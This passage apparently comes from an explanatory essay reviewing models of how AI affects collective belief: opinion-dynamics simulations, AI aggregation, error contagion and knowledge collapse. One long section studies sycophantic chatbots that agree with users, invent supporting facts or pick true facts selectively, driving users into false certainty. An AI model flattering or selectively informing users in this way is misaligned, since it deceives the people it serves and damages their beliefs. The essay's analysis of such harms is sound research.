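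The instructions pushed the agents in this direction by describing the authority as an expert, setting each agent's level of trust in it, and requiring an unambiguous stance. In one published exchange, an agent with "slightly elevated" trust believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy because of her pride. The authority answered that her decision reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent immediately switched sides. Few people with strong opinions would give them up so easily. The simulated people also never received new facts. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include some, since lock-in requires beliefs that resist evidence.

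The move to an extreme needs a separate explanation, because an average can't be more extreme than the opinions that go into it. The language models may be responsible. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models distort opinions when they put them into words to pass them on. The GPT models it tested exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Meta's Llama shifted them all downwards. In simulated populations that updated freely, these distortions built up into a confident, wrong consensus, but populations anchored to their initial opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen variant, moved only a little. If GPT-4.1-Nano also exaggerates, a simulated group could drift to an extreme where a human group would not.

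Other simulations also suggest that results depend on which model plays the people. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot averaging closely, while Mistral Large agents did not. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that agents had biases unrelated to the opinions they started with.

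Questions with a right answer are a better test of false beliefs. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of LLMs that started mostly right converged on the truth, and those that started mostly wrong settled confidently on a wrong answer. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 didn't help. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that removing an established belief from a population was harder than preventing it from taking hold. These findings are useful for understanding groups of AI agents, which increasingly work together, but they are weak evidence about people, who have their own experience to draw on and don't all share one model's habits.

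### An AI that averages what people believe

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to the DeGroot model. Each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. The AI forms a weighted average of people's beliefs, and people then mix its output into their own:

$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \beta_i\,a(t)$$

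Here $a$ is the AI's output and $p_i$ is person $i$'s belief. The training weight $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$'s belief counts in the AI's data, $\beta_i$ is how much the person relies on the AI, and $T_{ij}$ is how much they listen to person $j$. The share of the AI's output that carries over from the previous round is $\rho$, so a low $\rho$ means fast updating. The group always reaches a consensus. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the simple average of everyone's original evidence.

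In an example with three people, the initial signals are 0, 3 and 6. The people trust each other equally, so without AI they average their signals and agree on 3, which is also the efficient answer. Suppose there is also an AI with training weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, perhaps because the first person posts much more online. Its first output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. By then the three people have talked and all believe 3. With a reliance of 0.5, they move halfway towards the AI, to 2.4. With ρ = 0.5, the AI moves halfway towards them, also to 2.4, and nothing changes after that. The learning gap has grown from 0 to 0.6. The first person now has 47% of the influence over the result, and the others have 27% each.

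Slower updating would make this worse. With ρ = 0.9, the consensus would be 2.0, because the AI would keep its first, skewed reading for longer. The AI could only do harm here, since three people who trust each other equally would average their evidence without its help.

### Divided societies and the speed of updating

An AI can be useful when people don't listen to each other evenly. Acemoglu and colleagues study a society with a majority and a minority, where people mostly have ties within their own group. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and two people are 20 times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. Efficient learning would give the majority's evidence 67% of the weight. The table shows the weight it gets under the paper's formula.

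| Share of AI's training data from majority | Majority's reliance on AI | Minority's reliance on AI | ρ | Majority's weight in the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 79% |
| 67% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 85% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 67% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 67% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |

Without AI, the majority has too much influence. An AI trained on both groups in proportion to their size almost removes the problem, but one trained mostly on the majority makes it worse. The last two rows are less obvious. If the majority follows the AI closely and the minority ignores it, the minority's views hardly move, so the AI gradually shifts towards them and the majority shifts with it. An AI that updates slowly shifts less because it keeps more of its initial estimate, which was balanced.

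The main theorem generalises this comparison. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that improve on having no AI in every society within a certain range, because no developer knows exactly how divided a society is or how much different people use the AI. They found a critical value of ρ below which essentially no training weights do this and above which some do. They prove that this value is 0.5 or higher, so at least half of the AI's output has to carry over from one round to the next. A round has no fixed length in days, so we can't turn this into a retraining schedule.

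The test is very demanding. The same weights have to work when one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other hardly at all, and vice versa. For a majority twice the minority's size, the range has to include societies in which people are more than 40 times as likely to have ties within their group. If both groups rely on the AI equally, the paper's formula makes the consensus a mixture of the consensus without AI and the AI's training weights. In that case, training the AI on data in proportion to population always improves on having no AI, however fast the AI updates. Fast updating is therefore dangerous mainly when some groups use AI much more than others, which seems a fairly realistic worry.

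The paper also finds that, when reliance is equal, the AI always makes learning worse if more than 80% of its training data comes from a majority of this size. The damage grows as the groups become more separate. The effect of deliberately favouring the minority is less predictable. Suppose only 40% of the data comes from the majority, people rely on the AI lightly (0.05), and ρ is 0.5. When the groups mix freely, the majority already has the right weight of 67%, and the AI lowers it to 64%. When people are five times as likely to have ties within their group, the AI helps by cutting the majority's weight from 76% to 70%. When they are 100 times as likely, the AI overshoots, cutting the weight from 80% to 52%, because the groups have too little contact to correct the tilt in its data.

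### One AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with several local aggregators, which could be specialised AI systems, local newspapers or professional bodies. Their model has two topics and two groups, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one topic. Each local aggregator learns about its topic from the group with that evidence, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does.

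Under these assumptions, local aggregators improve learning on both topics, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one. In the society from the table, a topic scores 100% if everyone ends up believing exactly what the informed group's evidence supports. Without any aggregator, the majority's topic scores 79% and the minority's 21%. With a global AI that has proportionate data and equal reliance, the scores are 68% and 32%. With local aggregators, they are 97% and 89%, if people's reliance is 0.5 on their own group's aggregator and 0.25 on the other group's. The global AI's two scores always add up to 100%, because giving a group more weight on its own topic also gives it more weight on the topic it knows nothing about.

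Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. The local aggregators start with information about who the experts are, while the global AI has to use the same training weights for every topic. A real LLM can learn to give cardiologists more weight on hearts and mechanics more weight on brakes. The model also gives uninformed people a starting belief of zero and averages it in as if they had evidence for zero. In practice, someone with no opinion about a topic would often adopt the expert's. The theorem is a good argument against an AI that gives people the same weight on every topic, but whether current chatbots do that is an empirical question.

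### What changes with other assumptions

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, reach a more alarming conclusion, that small errors can grow without limit. They don't track what people believe, only how far beliefs are from the truth. Errors spread between people, the AI retrains on the average error, and its output adds errors to what people hear. Errors die out if

$$(1-\delta)\,[(1-s)\,g + s\,(1-\kappa)] < 1$$

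where δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget each round, $s$ is the share of their information that comes from AI, $g$ is how much human networks amplify errors as they pass them on, and κ is the share of AI errors that a regulator filters out. (The paper uses other letters for $s$ and $g$.) Suppose people catch 10% of errors, networks amplify them by a factor of 1.2, AI supplies 30% of information, and there is no filtering. The left-hand side is 1.026, so errors grow. Filtering out about 10% of the AI's errors would be enough to stop this.

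The same formula implies that errors can grow only if they would already have grown without any AI. This requires $g$ to be above 1, meaning that errors get bigger as people pass them on. In the example, the left-hand side is 1.08 with no AI, higher than with AI at 30%, and it falls to 0.99 with AI at 50%. AI reduces the danger here because its output replaces rumours that people would have amplified. Retraining still does harm compared with an AI whose errors stay the same, and AI might also increase $g$ itself, for instance by making rumours more shareable. Bos and Bosi's equations are approximations for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show that errors start to grow but not where the growth ends.

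The speed of retraining doesn't appear in this condition, though it was central for Acemoglu and colleagues. They measure how far a guaranteed consensus ends up from the best answer, which depends on whose evidence the AI kept. Bos and Bosi instead ask whether errors grow or shrink, and retraining speed affects only how quickly they do so.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents another model in the DeGroot tradition, in which AI systems adapt to their users. In one limiting case, they match the users so closely that they have no influence on the long-run result. But this model tracks people's positions, not how confident they are. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, an AI that only repeated a user's own belief to her would still make her more confident.

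In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a slow AI can do well partly because it preserves the only evidence anyone will ever get. In a changing world, it would be out of date. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adapts an older model in which people can either study a changing world for themselves or copy others with less effort. Copying helps when few people do it. As it spreads, more people copy outdated knowledge, until the population is no better adapted than if everyone had studied the world alone. An AI that learns from people makes copying even easier. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) found the same result with several AI systems, but the population did much better when the simulation directed each learner to a suitable source. Neither the Qiu model nor the Acemoglu model includes the idea behind "knowledge collapse", that people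 may stop gathering evidence because AI answers take less effort to get.

The assumption that trust never responds to experience may matter most. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) drops it and lets simulated people learn how good the AI's answers are from their own results and from their peers. Learning from peers made them agree about the AI but didn't by itself make them trust it too much. They stopped checking answers when seeing others accept AI output made unchecked use feel normal. People who don't check can't find out that their trust is misplaced, so they can keep trusting the AI even when its answers are bad. In the simulations, changing the feedback people received prevented this collapse in checking.

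## A model of one person and a chatbot that agrees with them

A feedback loop can also form between a single person and a chatbot, rather than across a whole population as in those models. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled such a conversation to explain why some people come out of long chats dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Sycophancy is often suspected as the cause, and they tested whether it could mislead even someone who reasons without error.

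### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out giving each a 50% chance. In the model's world they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately samples two facts, such as the day's news stories about vaccines. Because vaccines are safe, each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, these figures would be reversed.
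3. The chatbot replies with a claim about one of the facts. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever claim would most strengthen the user's belief in what she just said, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how far to change her mind when she gets new evidence. It says to multiply the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true:

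$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

A randomly chosen fact is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely to point towards danger if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each fact that points towards danger therefore multiplies the user's odds of danger by 1.5, and each fact that points towards safety divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If she starts at 50%, eleven more replies for danger than for safety take her to 98.9%. A twelfth takes her to 99.2%, because the odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

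A "naive" user does this arithmetic perfectly but assumes that every reply is impartial, so she gives an invented claim the same weight as a real one. She may end up believing that vaccines are dangerous because the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, even though it is not designed to convince her of this.

### What happens to naive users

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100%. For each value, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. To separate the effect of flattery from that of unreliability, they also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, whatever the user had said. A third chatbot, the "factual sycophant", reported only facts but chose the ones that agreed with the user.

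The paper presents the results as graphs. The approximate rates below are calculated from the model's rules.

| Chatbot | Users deluded if half of replies are of this kind | Users deluded if all are |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophant that can invent facts | 31% | 50% |
| Random inventor | 5% | 23% |
| Factual sycophant | 5% | 15% |

Even with a fully impartial chatbot the rate is about 0.7%, because long runs of misleading facts occasionally occur. The middle column may be more realistic, as Chandra and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 50–70% of responses were sycophantic across a range of leading models.

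The first two chatbots invent things equally often, so the gap between them comes from the feedback. If the random chatbot invents something that suggests vaccines are dangerous, its next invention is as likely as not to suggest they are safe. A similar invention from the sycophantic chatbot makes the user more likely to say that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot then supports that view again.

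A chatbot can also mislead someone by telling only the truth, though it is less obvious how. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the factual sycophant can support her if at least one of its two facts points that way, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. An impartial reply would support her 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, the factual sycophant supports danger only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. A user at 50% voices the two opinions equally often, so the chatbot supports danger in 40% of its replies on average, the same as an impartial one. Its selection of facts therefore does no harm on average at the start. But once the user is more than about 71% confident of the falsehood, most replies support it, and she passes that level after receiving three more replies for danger than for safety.

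The results depend heavily on the 50% starting point. Chandra and colleagues say that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates without changing the pattern, but the drop is steep. Even if every reply is sycophantic and may be made up, a user who starts out 77% confident that vaccines are safe ends up deluded only about 3% of the time, compared with about 97% for a user who starts out 77% confident that they are dangerous. The model therefore gives good reason to worry about people who already half-believe something false, and much less reason to worry about everyone else.

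### A user who knows about flattery

One possible remedy is to warn people that chatbots flatter. The model represents a warned person as an "informed" user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the chatbot and vaccines together.

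If she thinks half of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic and that it can make things up in them, a reply that agrees with her multiplies the odds of her opinion by only 1.14, because she would probably have heard agreement even if she were wrong. A reply that disagrees still divides those odds by the full 1.5, because only a reply that isn't sycophantic would disagree.

Awareness of sycophancy makes spirals much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. When 10–50% of replies from a chatbot that can invent facts were sycophantic, informed users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Beyond 60% the rate of spiralling fell, because the flattery became easy to detect. Users who detect it still don't learn the truth, because they correctly conclude that they can learn little about vaccines from the chatbot, and their confidence stays near 50%.

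Surprisingly, the sycophant that states only facts misleads informed users more often than the one that invents claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to spot when every claim is true. Another reason is that selected facts are still evidence. If half the replies are sycophantic but all are true, an agreeing reply should multiply the odds by 1.38, so even a wary user is right to take it fairly seriously.

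By probability theory, someone who starts at 50% and has a correct model of her source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident of a falsehood. For the informed user, this limit holds on average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reports a rerun of the model with 50 rounds, in which this happened to fewer than 0.2% of informed users at every level of sycophancy, compared with 44.5% of naive users when 80% of replies were sycophantic. The title of the paper by Chandra and colleagues is therefore slightly misleading, because the alarming percentages all belong to users who reason ideally from a false assumption about the chatbot. A small rate can still matter at scale, and Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

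### Why knowing the strategy is not a full defence

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in an economic model from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the model, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must report the full outcome honestly.

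The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows why he designed the investigation this way, but she still lacks the information a better one would have produced, so she is right to convict by her own standard.

But the prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. The judge thinks 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and 40 are certainly innocent, which averages out to 30%, the share who are really guilty. The standard of proof therefore matters a lot. If the judge required 99% certainty, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 30.3% of cases, and only about 3 defendants in 1,000 would be wrongly convicted. The chatbot model also uses a 99% threshold, but people may act on much weaker beliefs, such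 as enough doubt to skip a flu shot. A user who starts at 50% and understands her source has at most a 1% chance of becoming 99% confident in a falsehood, but up to a 25% chance of becoming 80% confident in one.

The comparison is loose in other ways. The prosecutor always wants the same verdict, whereas the sycophantic chatbot supports whichever side the user takes. The prosecutor also has to commit to an investigation and can't hide its result, while a factual sycophant hides the fact it leaves out. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) notes that senders in models without such commitment typically do less well. The comparison does show that a user can know exactly how someone selects her evidence and still be unable to recover what they left out.

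### Friends, newspapers and closing the chat

The simulated user has no source except the chatbot. If she also read a newspaper that gave her impartial facts of the same strength, it would do little to offset the flattery. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, each flattering reply moves her a full step further toward it, while each newspaper fact moves her back only a fifth of a step on average, because 60% of the facts point toward the truth and 40% point away from it. She would need five newspaper facts to offset one reply. If each fact were stronger evidence, right 90% of the time, one would offset about four replies.

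*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes outside evidence in a continuous version of the model and gives the user a tendency to drift back to her original outlook. The strength of the feedback is the product of how closely the chatbot echoes her and how much she is swayed by flattery. When she has no initial leaning and the critical strength is 1, she returns to 50% confidence if the feedback is weaker than that. Above 1, the equations imply that she settles on one side or the other, with about 83% confidence at a strength of 1.5 and 90% at 2. In the terms used earlier, this lock-in is difficult but possible to reverse, because steady evidence for the truth can still bring her back from a false belief. That evidence has to be nearly three times as strong at a feedback strength of 2 as at 1.5.

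The model also leaves out the user's friends. Konigsberg adds one, who talks with the user for ten rounds after the chatbot conversation and treats the user's statements as honest evidence. When every chatbot reply was sycophantic and could be invented, a naive user's friend ended up, on average, 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than when the chatbot was impartial. For an informed user's friend, the gap was 9.8 points, even though the informed user was almost never deluded.

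Konigsberg calls this contagion and concludes that vigilance protects the user but does little to protect the people she talks to. A simpler explanation is that the informed user has learned nothing she could pass on, because a fully sycophantic chatbot's replies don't depend on whether vaccines are safe. Her friend therefore stays at 50% on average. Since the friend lacks information rather than having picked up a false belief, her situation is closer to an epistemic bubble than to an infection. This version also assumes that the friend only listens, whereas a real friend might know something about vaccines and say so.

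The user in the model also can't leave early. Every conversation runs for 100 rounds, and it takes at least twelve to raise her confidence from 50% to 99%. Some real users get bored or suspicious and stop, but those who enjoy agreement may stay longest, which would make the problem worse than it is in the model.

The simulated chatbot is also simplified, because it responds only to the user's latest opinion. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people who reported harm from chatbots. A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot only mirrored the user. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, an effect that Chandra and colleagues leave out of their model.

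Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, set up to be highly sycophantic, and every simulated user spiralled. The user was still a set of equations, so the result is better evidence of how agreeable GPT-4o can be than of how people respond. Their proposed safeguard cut the rate of spiralling to 16.5%, partly by resetting the simulated user's belief to an earlier value, which nobody can do to a person. Another safeguard, tested in the purely simulated version, prevented every spiral, but only by holding users' beliefs near 50%, so they also learned nothing.

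### A thousand separate conversations

If a thousand naive users each talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot that could invent facts, about 500 would become sure that vaccines are dangerous and about 500 that they are safe. Their average belief that vaccines are dangerous would stay at 50%. Chance early in the conversation would decide much of the outcome. If the chatbot's first reply supported the false claim that vaccines are dangerous, the user would end up believing it about 74% of the time.

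This danger differs from the one in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, where a whole group settles on the same wrong answer. Here beliefs fragment down to the individual, because each person becomes certain alone and there is no common false belief. One user might be convinced that she has refuted a law of physics and another that his neighbour is a spy, and neither would have any reason to believe the other. Many other people could point out each error, provided the deluded user still talks to them and trusts them.

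The outcome is different if the users lean the same way before they start chatting. If a rumour had left all thousand of them 77% confident that vaccines were dangerous, about 970 would become nearly certain of it, even though the chatbot favours neither side of the question.

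## A model in which AI advice erodes shared knowledge

In the models described so far, AI does harm by spreading errors or agreeing with them. Good advice could also do harm if people who rely on it stop learning things that others need to know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, accurate AI advice at first helps everyone who follows it, but over the long run it can destroy the general knowledge that makes the advice useful. They call this outcome knowledge collapse.

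### Learning for oneself and for others

In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The symptoms mean little to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease, so context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own in the model.

The same effort gives people knowledge for solving their own problems and knowledge that others can use. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and learns something other engineers could use. She does it to repair her system, because what she adds to engineers' shared knowledge is too small to benefit her. If an AI agent repairs the system instead, she loses nothing, but other engineers can no longer learn from her.

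General knowledge also needs upkeep, because new diseases appear and financial products change. The model measures the stock of it by its precision, $X$, as if everyone were estimating a quantity that keeps moving:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's learning effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much their effort reveals, and $\Sigma^2$ is how much the world changes between periods. If $\Sigma^2$ is 1 and nobody learns anything, a stock of 1 falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4.

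People choose their effort by weighing its cost against better decisions of their own:

$$e^{\alpha-1} = c\,P(X)\,P'(Y)$$

$P$ is the chance that an estimate is close enough to be useful, $Y$ is the precision of what a person knows about her own situation, and $c$ is a constant. (The paper uses other letters for some of these.) More general knowledge raises $P(X)$, which makes learning more worthwhile, but AI advice raises $Y$, which makes learning less worthwhile because extra precision helps less and less. An estimate is close enough 68% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at a precision of 4, so further improvements can add only 5 percentage points.

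### When knowledge has a tipping point

The exponent α determines how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. If the reward falls by 1%, they cut their effort by about 1/(α − 1) percent, which is called the elasticity of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse is a trap only if the elasticity is above 4. At 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 34%, which is a very strong response.

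The threshold of 4 comes from the model's behavior when general knowledge is almost gone. The effort needed to maintain a tiny stock $X$ is proportional to $X^2$. The reward for learning is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so the effort people choose is proportional to $X$ raised to half the elasticity. When the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed as $X$ falls, and the remaining knowledge disappears. The threshold depends on the model's details, and would be 2 if people's contributions to general knowledge grew with the square of their effort.

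When the elasticity is below the threshold, a society with any general knowledge moves towards a single stable level of it. More accurate AI still lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit. A low elasticity therefore makes the damage reversible but doesn't prevent it.

Above the threshold, shared knowledge can have two stable levels, one high and one at zero, with a tipping point between them. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. If AI becomes more accurate than that, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

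### Why removing the AI may not be enough

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, offer a simplified version in which a fixed share of knowledge goes out of date each year. With invented numbers and a simple rule for how much people learn, the stock $K$ might change like this:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 10\,(1-s)\,\frac{K_t^2}{K_t^2 + 40^2}$$

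Each year 10% of the stock of knowledge goes out of date. The second term is the knowledge that learning adds, where $s$ is the share of learning that AI displaces. The fraction at the end reflects the assumption that people learn more when they have more general knowledge to build on.

Without AI, the stock is stable at 80, where people both gain and lose 8 units a year. The tipping point is 20. The stock climbs to 80 if it starts just above that level and falls to zero if it starts just below.

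If AI displaces half of all learning, no positive stock can sustain itself, and the 80 units shrink to about 35 after 20 years, 23 after 30 and 13 after 40. If the AI disappeared after 20 years, the stock would climb back to 80. If it disappeared after 40 years, people would gain about 1 unit a year and lose 1.3, so the stock would keep falling even without the AI. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it also occurred in the newspaper town.

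Small improvements in AI can also have large effects. If AI displaces slightly less than 20% of learning, the upper stable level is a little above 40. If it displaces slightly more, that level no longer exists and the stock eventually falls to zero.

### Better advice and worse decisions

Suppose a decision succeeds only if a person is right about both the general facts and her own situation. Before AI, people are right about the general facts 90% of the time and about their own situations 60% of the time, so 54% of decisions succeed. AI advice raises the 60% to 90%, and 81% of decisions succeed. If people then learn less and are right about the general facts only 50% of the time, success falls to 45%, lower than the 54% before AI. Each person was still right to take the advice, because no one person's learning could have preserved the general knowledge.

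Making good advice more accurate brings only small gains, while losing general knowledge does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarcer. Under a mild technical condition, Acemoglu and colleagues show that long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some point and falls after it. That point can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism, in which AI systems get worse as developers train them on AI-written text.

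### Pooling, a moratorium and a cap

Pooling knowledge better, for instance through public forums and open repositories, is the one remedy with no downside in the model. It raises the high stable level and lowers the tipping point. In the example, if each unit of effort added 60% more to the shared stock, the tipping point without AI would fall from 20 to about 11, so even a society with 13 units left could recover once the AI was gone. But pooling has diminishing returns. In large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the AI accuracy that society can tolerate by only the same amount. Sending everything through one AI could also backfire, as it did when Acemoglu and colleagues compared local and global sources in the averaging model.

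The other remedy is to make AI advice less accurate by adding random noise. The regulator first suppresses the advice entirely, so that people learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of shared knowledge, and then permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximises welfare. The table applies this to the example, using a cap under which AI displaces only 10% of learning. That cap raises the tipping point from 20 to about 24.

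| Years of heavy AI use | Stock left | Cap imposed at once | Moratorium, then cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 30 | 23 | Collapses | Recovers after a 9-year moratorium |
| 40 | 13 | Collapses | Collapses |

*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the authors' research centre, the MIT Stone Center, says a two-phase policy is necessary in general. The paper's own result is narrower, because the moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is still high and fails if the stock has already fallen below the tipping point that would exist without AI.

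The proof also counts only average welfare over an infinite future, so even a century-long moratorium does not lower welfare by this measure. The cap leaves little room for error. In very large communities, the best precision for AI advice is 1/α times the precision that causes complete collapse. A trap requires α to be below 1.25, so the best precision is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, and a regulator would have to find it without knowing α.

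### An earlier model of narrowing knowledge

Peterson (2024) had already used the term in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* for a narrowing of the information that people have and consider worth having. In Peterson's simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose whether to draw ideas from the full range of knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that offers only ideas near the middle. The latest 100 ideas form the public's picture of the world. The distance between this picture and the truth is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common.

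After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when its ideas were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. The damage built up because each generation assumed the ideas it inherited were the full range. Without new generations, people lost rare ideas, but the loss did not keep growing. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did. This supports Peterson's assumption about AI, though not the prediction about later generations.

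Peterson's model includes an incentive that counteracts collapse. As rare ideas become scarcer, finding one earns a bigger reward, and people who are quick to notice this go looking for them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) includes a similar incentive. Finding things out for oneself is more rewarding when AI is unreliable, so some people keep doing it. In the trap described by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, people with less general knowledge gain less from learning, so their incentive to learn weakens.

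Which force is stronger probably depends on who does the learning. A doctor may gain little from studying a patient's symptoms if nobody understands the disease, but the first researcher to understand it could gain a lot. The trap depends on the assumption that nobody earns anything by adding to general knowledge, but universities, patents and scientific prizes exist partly to reward people for doing so.

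### Can AI replace what people stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi accept that people who rely on AI may contribute too little to general knowledge, but they make five objections to the model. The most important is that the model assumes AI adds no general knowledge of its own. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions any biologist can use. They add that AI could help people share more, for example by writing public documentation of an engineer's repair.

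AI's results in 2026 strengthen this objection. Willison (2026) describes ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model solved for less than $2,000 each. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. The solutions are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found new cryptographic weaknesses.

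But the objection applies only to the basic version of the model. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add general knowledge directly, as they say it can in formal proof checking. Knowledge then never falls to zero. Because the world changes, the stock of knowledge has a maximum size. If AI alone added precision equal to half that maximum each period, the stock would settle at half the maximum even if people learned nothing. In the 80-unit example, an AI that displaced half of all learning but added 4 units a year would bring the stock back to 80 from any starting point.

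The extension keeps AI's contribution to general knowledge fixed while its advice improves. That assumption now looks too pessimistic for mathematics, where the same progress improves the advice and increases the contribution. If the contribution also grew without limit, the equation implies that general knowledge would approach its maximum.

Other fields are harder to judge. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but somebody has to observe elderly patients to learn whether a new drug harms them. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories. Even in mathematics, people have done some of the upkeep. Thomas Bloom, who curates a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had to work out what some of the ambiguous ones meant (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The new results are therefore good evidence against a collapse of all general knowledge, but weaker evidence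 about fields where facts change quickly and checking them requires slow observation.

### The other objections

Kallel and El Louadi also object that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to AI. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning when other people stop. Researchers could measure the response by comparing workplaces that adopt AI at different times and tracking how much their staff share publicly. But the result couldn't be substituted for the threshold of 4, which concerns how effort responds to the reward for learning, not to AI. Researchers would also need to see what people do with the time they save. Falling activity on question-and-answer sites fits the model, but programmers may be sharing their reasoning elsewhere or working on harder problems that produce more general knowledge.

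Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines. The result would be worth knowing, but it can't refute the basic model, which keeps the AI's accuracy fixed. In that model, the advice stays accurate but becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to combine with it.

They also argue that the model divides knowledge too rigidly into two kinds, since AI may create new skills that the model doesn't count, such as judging a machine's answer. This is a fair criticism of the welfare results, though people may need general knowledge to judge the answer.

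Kallel and El Louadi object that people have made similar predictions before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi admit that AI may be different because it can replace reasoning as well as memory. Societies have also lost knowledge in the past. Peterson mentions the Roman recipe for concrete and hunter-gatherers' ability to identify thousands of plants, although no new information technology caused either loss.

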